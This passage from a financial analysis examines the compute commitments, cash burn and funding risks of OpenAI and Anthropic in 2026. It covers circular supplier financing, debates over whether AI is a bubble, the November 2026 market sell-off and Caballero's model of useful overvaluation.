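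These totals mix plans with contracts, so they are a poor basis for comparing the two firms. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted only signed contracts and found $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. It listed $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the company could cut its spending.

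OpenAI is losing money much faster than Anthropic. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $13.5 billion, compared with Anthropic's $567 million, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). With annualized revenue of about $50 billion, OpenAI was spending roughly $2 for every dollar it earned. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

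In December, Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut its latest fundraising target to $20 billion, about five months of spending at the 2026 rate. But OpenAI also raised $122 billion in March. If all of that arrived in cash, the two rounds would cover the expected burn for 2026 and 2027 and leave $57 billion. OpenAI's funding is therefore more likely to become a problem in 2028 than in 2027.

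### If revenue arrives two years late

Suppose a firm like Anthropic starts with an assumed $200 billion of cash, $80 billion from before its listing and $120 billion from the share sales. It spends 30 percent of its revenue on costs other than compute. The first year's compute bill comes from Anthropic's filing. The later bills are assumed, but fit the filing's total for the end of 2030. In the late case, revenue stays at $68 billion for two years and then follows the original plan:

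| Year to September | Compute bill | Planned revenue | Cash left, on time | Late revenue | Cash left, two years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $71 billion | $110 billion | $206 billion | $68 billion | $177 billion |
| 2028 | $105 billion | $170 billion | $220 billion | $68 billion | $119 billion |
| 2029 | $120 billion | $220 billion | $254 billion | $110 billion | $76 billion |
| 2030 | $125 billion | $270 billion | $318 billion | $170 billion | $70 billion |

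The firm survives the delay only because it sold shares when it could. With just the $80 billion it had before the listing, it would run out of money at the end of the second year. If revenue never rose above $68 billion, even $200 billion would run out during the fourth year.

Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning he expects revenue to do better about nine times out of ten. If his forecasts are sound, the company should be able to pay its bills in most bad years. However, Anthropic has signed many more contracts since then.

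A firm can also pay all its bills and still earn too little from what it bought. The Financial Times calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $602 billion a year to earn a 20 percent after-tax return on its commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026). That is close to the $622 billion a year needed to justify a $1.5 trillion price.

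OpenAI has less room for delay. If the $856 billion of compute and the $278 billion of cash burn both cover 2026 to 2030, customers have to supply at least the remaining $578 billion. Suppose OpenAI plans for revenue of $40 billion in 2026, then $70 billion, $110 billion, $155 billion and $203 billion in the following years. If revenue stays at $50 billion in 2027 and 2028 and then follows the plan two years late, customers supply only $320 billion by the end of 2030. OpenAI would have to find another $258 billion or cut its spending.

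OpenAI could still avoid bankruptcy by selling shares. At its November valuation of $1.25 trillion, it could raise $258 billion by selling new investors 17 percent of the company. But two years of flat revenue would probably lower the price, and at half that valuation it would have to sell 29 percent to raise the same amount. Existing shareholders could then lose much of their share of the profits from general AI, even if OpenAI eventually built it.

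### How circular funding works

Frontier firms raise some of their money from the companies that sell them computing. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI firm, with all amounts assumed:

| Step | Effect on the chip maker |
|---|---|
| The chip maker buys new shares in the AI firm | Its cash falls by $10 billion |
| The AI firm pays a cloud company $10 billion for computing | None yet |
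| The cloud company spends $6 billion of this on chips | It reports $6 billion of revenue |

At Nvidia's 56 percent profit margin, the chip maker earns about $3.4 billion. If investors expect that profit every year and pay 25 times as much for it, the chip maker's value rises by $84 billion. Yet it has less cash than when it started, and nobody outside the circle has paid for any AI.

In *AI is probably not a bubble*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford compares this with a car company that lends a customer the money to buy its car. He calls the arrangement unprecedented in scale but "not fundamentally unsound", because it works if the customer repays the loan. Suppliers in many industries give credit, and they often know better than a bank whether a customer's business is sound.

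The comparison is imperfect because a car buyer usually repays from a salary unrelated to the car company, while an AI firm has to repay from AI revenue or from other investors. Another difference is that Nvidia bought shares in OpenAI instead of lending it money. Shares have no repayment date, so OpenAI can survive a delay in profits more easily, but Nvidia bears more of the risk.

A supplier that funds an AI firm's purchases of its computing is giving ordinary supplier credit if the firm's own customers will eventually pay for that computing. The funding inflates reported demand if the firm would not have bought the computing without it and investors treat the sale as independent evidence that people want AI. In that case, the supplier can lose its investment and its customer at the same time.

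Comparing a supplier's investment in an AI company with the supplier's sales shows how much demand could be circular at most. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Even if Anthropic spent all of Amazon's new money there, at least three-quarters of the promised sales would need other funding. Nvidia once planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI but reduced this to $30 billion, as Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports. If all $30 billion came back as chip orders in one year, it would equal 14 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its last full financial year, compared with 46 percent for the original $100 billion.

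Anthropic's customers already pay it more than it spends on computing, so its current demand is mostly real, though meeting its future commitments depends on growth. OpenAI relies much more on investors to pay its suppliers.

Guarantees can hide a similar risk. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a company that borrowed about $35 billion, bought Google's chips and leased them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, guaranteed $29 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could lose future sales and have to repay the lenders.

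Some suppliers are also very small relative to what they have promised. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) calculates that the AI firms' commitments to the data-center company Nscale equal 3,133 times its yearly revenue. A company that size has to raise nearly all the construction money from others, so a frontier firm with enough cash could still miss its targets if a supplier couldn't borrow.

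### Wildeford's case that AI is probably not a bubble

In autumn 2025, when OpenAI was worth $500 billion, Wildeford argued that dot-com companies such as Pets.com lost money on every sale, while AI firms earn a reasonable margin before they pay for new infrastructure. He thought overbuilding, as with railways and fiber-optic cable, was the more serious danger. But customers used new AI data centers as soon as they opened, and the owners can switch the chips to other work if one product fails.

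Wildeford also points out that Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon could pay for their data centers from existing profits, so circular deals made up only a small part of the boom. Finally, unlike spending on railways, spending on AI could lead to general AI, a machine that does most of the economy's work. He considers this plausible enough to justify some of the spending.

Wildeford said he didn't know whether AI is a bubble. He gave a roughly 30 percent chance that AI-heavy shares would fall more than 20 percent in an AI-driven correction within three years. He thought it more likely, at about 55 percent, that AI would keep improving while OpenAI renegotiated some contracts and sold shares on poor terms, for example by going public at $300 billion instead of $500 billion.

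A year later, OpenAI's valuation had risen to $1.25 trillion, so he was too pessimistic about its price. The fall he considered less likely has arguably happened already. This doesn't show that his 30 percent estimate was wrong, since events with that probability happen often.

His point about scarce computing may be weakening. Nvidia reported very strong demand in November and raised its revenue forecast, but The Information has since reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for its chips. A glut would hurt the suppliers that borrowed to build data centers, as well as frontier firms committed to the old prices.

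### Whether scaling was bound to fail

The economist Servaas Storm was much more pessimistic, arguing in December 2025 that scaling, or improving AI by giving models more computing power and data, must fail. If that were true, frontier firms would be signing long contracts for computers that could never produce general AI.

The rapid growth in the time horizons METR measures, described earlier, counts strongly against the technical part of this argument. Firms did run short of computing power in 2026, which raised Anthropic's costs but didn't stop its models from improving.

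This progress doesn't prove that scaling alone works, since Anthropic credits better algorithms for most of the recent gains. A critic could reasonably ask whether firms that improve their models this way need $900 billion of computing. The firms' best answer is that they need chips both to find better algorithms and to run the resulting models for customers.

The link between better AI and higher revenue is less certain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost unchanged from two months earlier, even though the company had released GPT-6.2. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that this was nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal target for the fourth quarter. Two months is too short to establish a trend, but the delay in the example above could begin this way, with revenue flat while the technology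 keeps improving.

### The November 2026 sell-off and official warnings

The Nasdaq fell 10 percent in the week Anthropic listed. On Friday, November 20, it lost 5.3 percent and the S&P 500 lost 3.7 percent. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 14 percent that day, to 47.5 percent below their October 6 level. By then the company had lost more than $2.5 trillion in value.

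Investors had several reasons to sell: they doubted that AI spending would pay off, credit was getting harder to obtain, and voters had just backed limits on data centers. Nvidia also had its own troubles, including a scandal involving its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an investigation of its accounting by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. The fall in its share price is therefore a poor measure of how much investors' view of AI had changed.

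David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management told CNN that the sell-off was "not a fatal illness" and looked like a mild cold, according to KSL's *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year*. The market recovered somewhat. *Wall Street ends a chaotic week on high* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 had its best week since April 2025 and that Anthropic's shares rose back above their $83 offer price. But on December 4, the Nasdaq fell another 2.4 percent after the report about OpenAI's revenue, and Nvidia fell 7.8 percent.

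Anthropic completed its share sale just before the worst day, so the fall did not reduce the cash it raised. The fall hurt OpenAI's suppliers more. Oracle holds about $300 billion of contracts from OpenAI. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company insisted in November, after raising $20 billion, that this work was fully funded. Two weeks later, its shares were at their lowest in more than three years. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, had fallen below their 2025 IPO price. Lower share prices make it more expensive for these companies to raise money for future data centers, even if OpenAI can pay its own bills.

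Wildeford's essay lists the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England among those who were already calling AI a bubble in 2025. Their warnings were of little use for timing the fall. An investor who sold at the start of 2026 missed a Nasdaq gain that reached 18.7 percent at the October peak, though by November 20 the index was down more than 2 percent for the year.

In January, the Bank for International Settlements rated as "moderate" the danger that a fall in share prices would damage lenders and the wider economy. That is little reassurance to shareholders, because central banks are mainly concerned with this wider damage rather than with shareholders' losses.

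### Caballero's model of a useful overvaluation

A boom could leave the economy richer even if investors paid too much. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models how this might happen. AI equipment does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. As they get richer they save a larger part of their income, and accept a lower return on their savings. In the long run, the return they require is:

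required return = (ρ − x) / (1 + θW)

Here W is the value of installed capital at its normal price, ρ is the owners' impatience, and θ measures how strongly wealth makes them want to save. The variable x is the extra yearly return that investors wrongly expect from capital during a boom.

Suppose ρ is 8 percent, θ is 1, and new capital earns 3 percent after wear and tear while companies are installing AI. W is measured in years of national output. If W is 1 and investors make no mistake, they require a 4 percent return, so they don't build. If W is above 1.67, they require less than 3 percent, and the larger stock of capital can sustain itself. The economy therefore stays below 1.67, even though everyone's investment would be worthwhile once W passed that level.

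Overoptimism can carry it across. At a W of 1, investors who expect an extra 2 percentage points require only 3 percent, which is what the capital really earns. They need less optimism as the capital accumulates:

| Value of capital (W) | Extra return investors must expect |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 points |
| 1.2 | 1.4 points |
| 1.33 | 1.0 point |
| 1.67 | 0 |

Meanwhile, disappointing results reduce investors' optimism. In the model, a belief that starts at x₀ shrinks to x₀ / (1 + ht) after t years, where h is how quickly investors learn. If they first expect 4 extra points and h is 0.25, they expect 1.33 after eight years. If W has reached 1.3 by then, expecting 1.1 points is enough to sustain the boom, so it continues. If W has reached only 1.2, they need to expect 1.4, so investment collapses and the economy returns to where it began.

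Interest rates rise during the boom because companies compete for money to build. They fall below their original level only if the economy reaches the richer state. The 10-year Treasury yield of about 5 percent in early December 2026 is consistent with the boom, but ordinary inflation could also explain it.

Caballero substantially revised the model in July 2026. The high valuations were rational in the January version, but in the revision the boom starts only if investors temporarily misprice capital. This makes the model less reassuring for shareholders, although workers still earn higher wages in the richer economy.

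Caballero doesn't estimate where the real threshold lies, and the numbers above are only illustrations. Short-lived equipment makes the threshold harder to reach, because companies have to keep replacing old chips while they try to increase the total number they have.

The model also treats all capital as one investment, so it can't show whether a frontier firm would survive the correction. But it does predict how the price of capital changes relative to the cost of building it. If optimism fades too soon, that price falls and the boom fails. If optimism lasts long enough, the economy keeps the data centers, but the price still returns to normal and investors who bought near the peak lose money.
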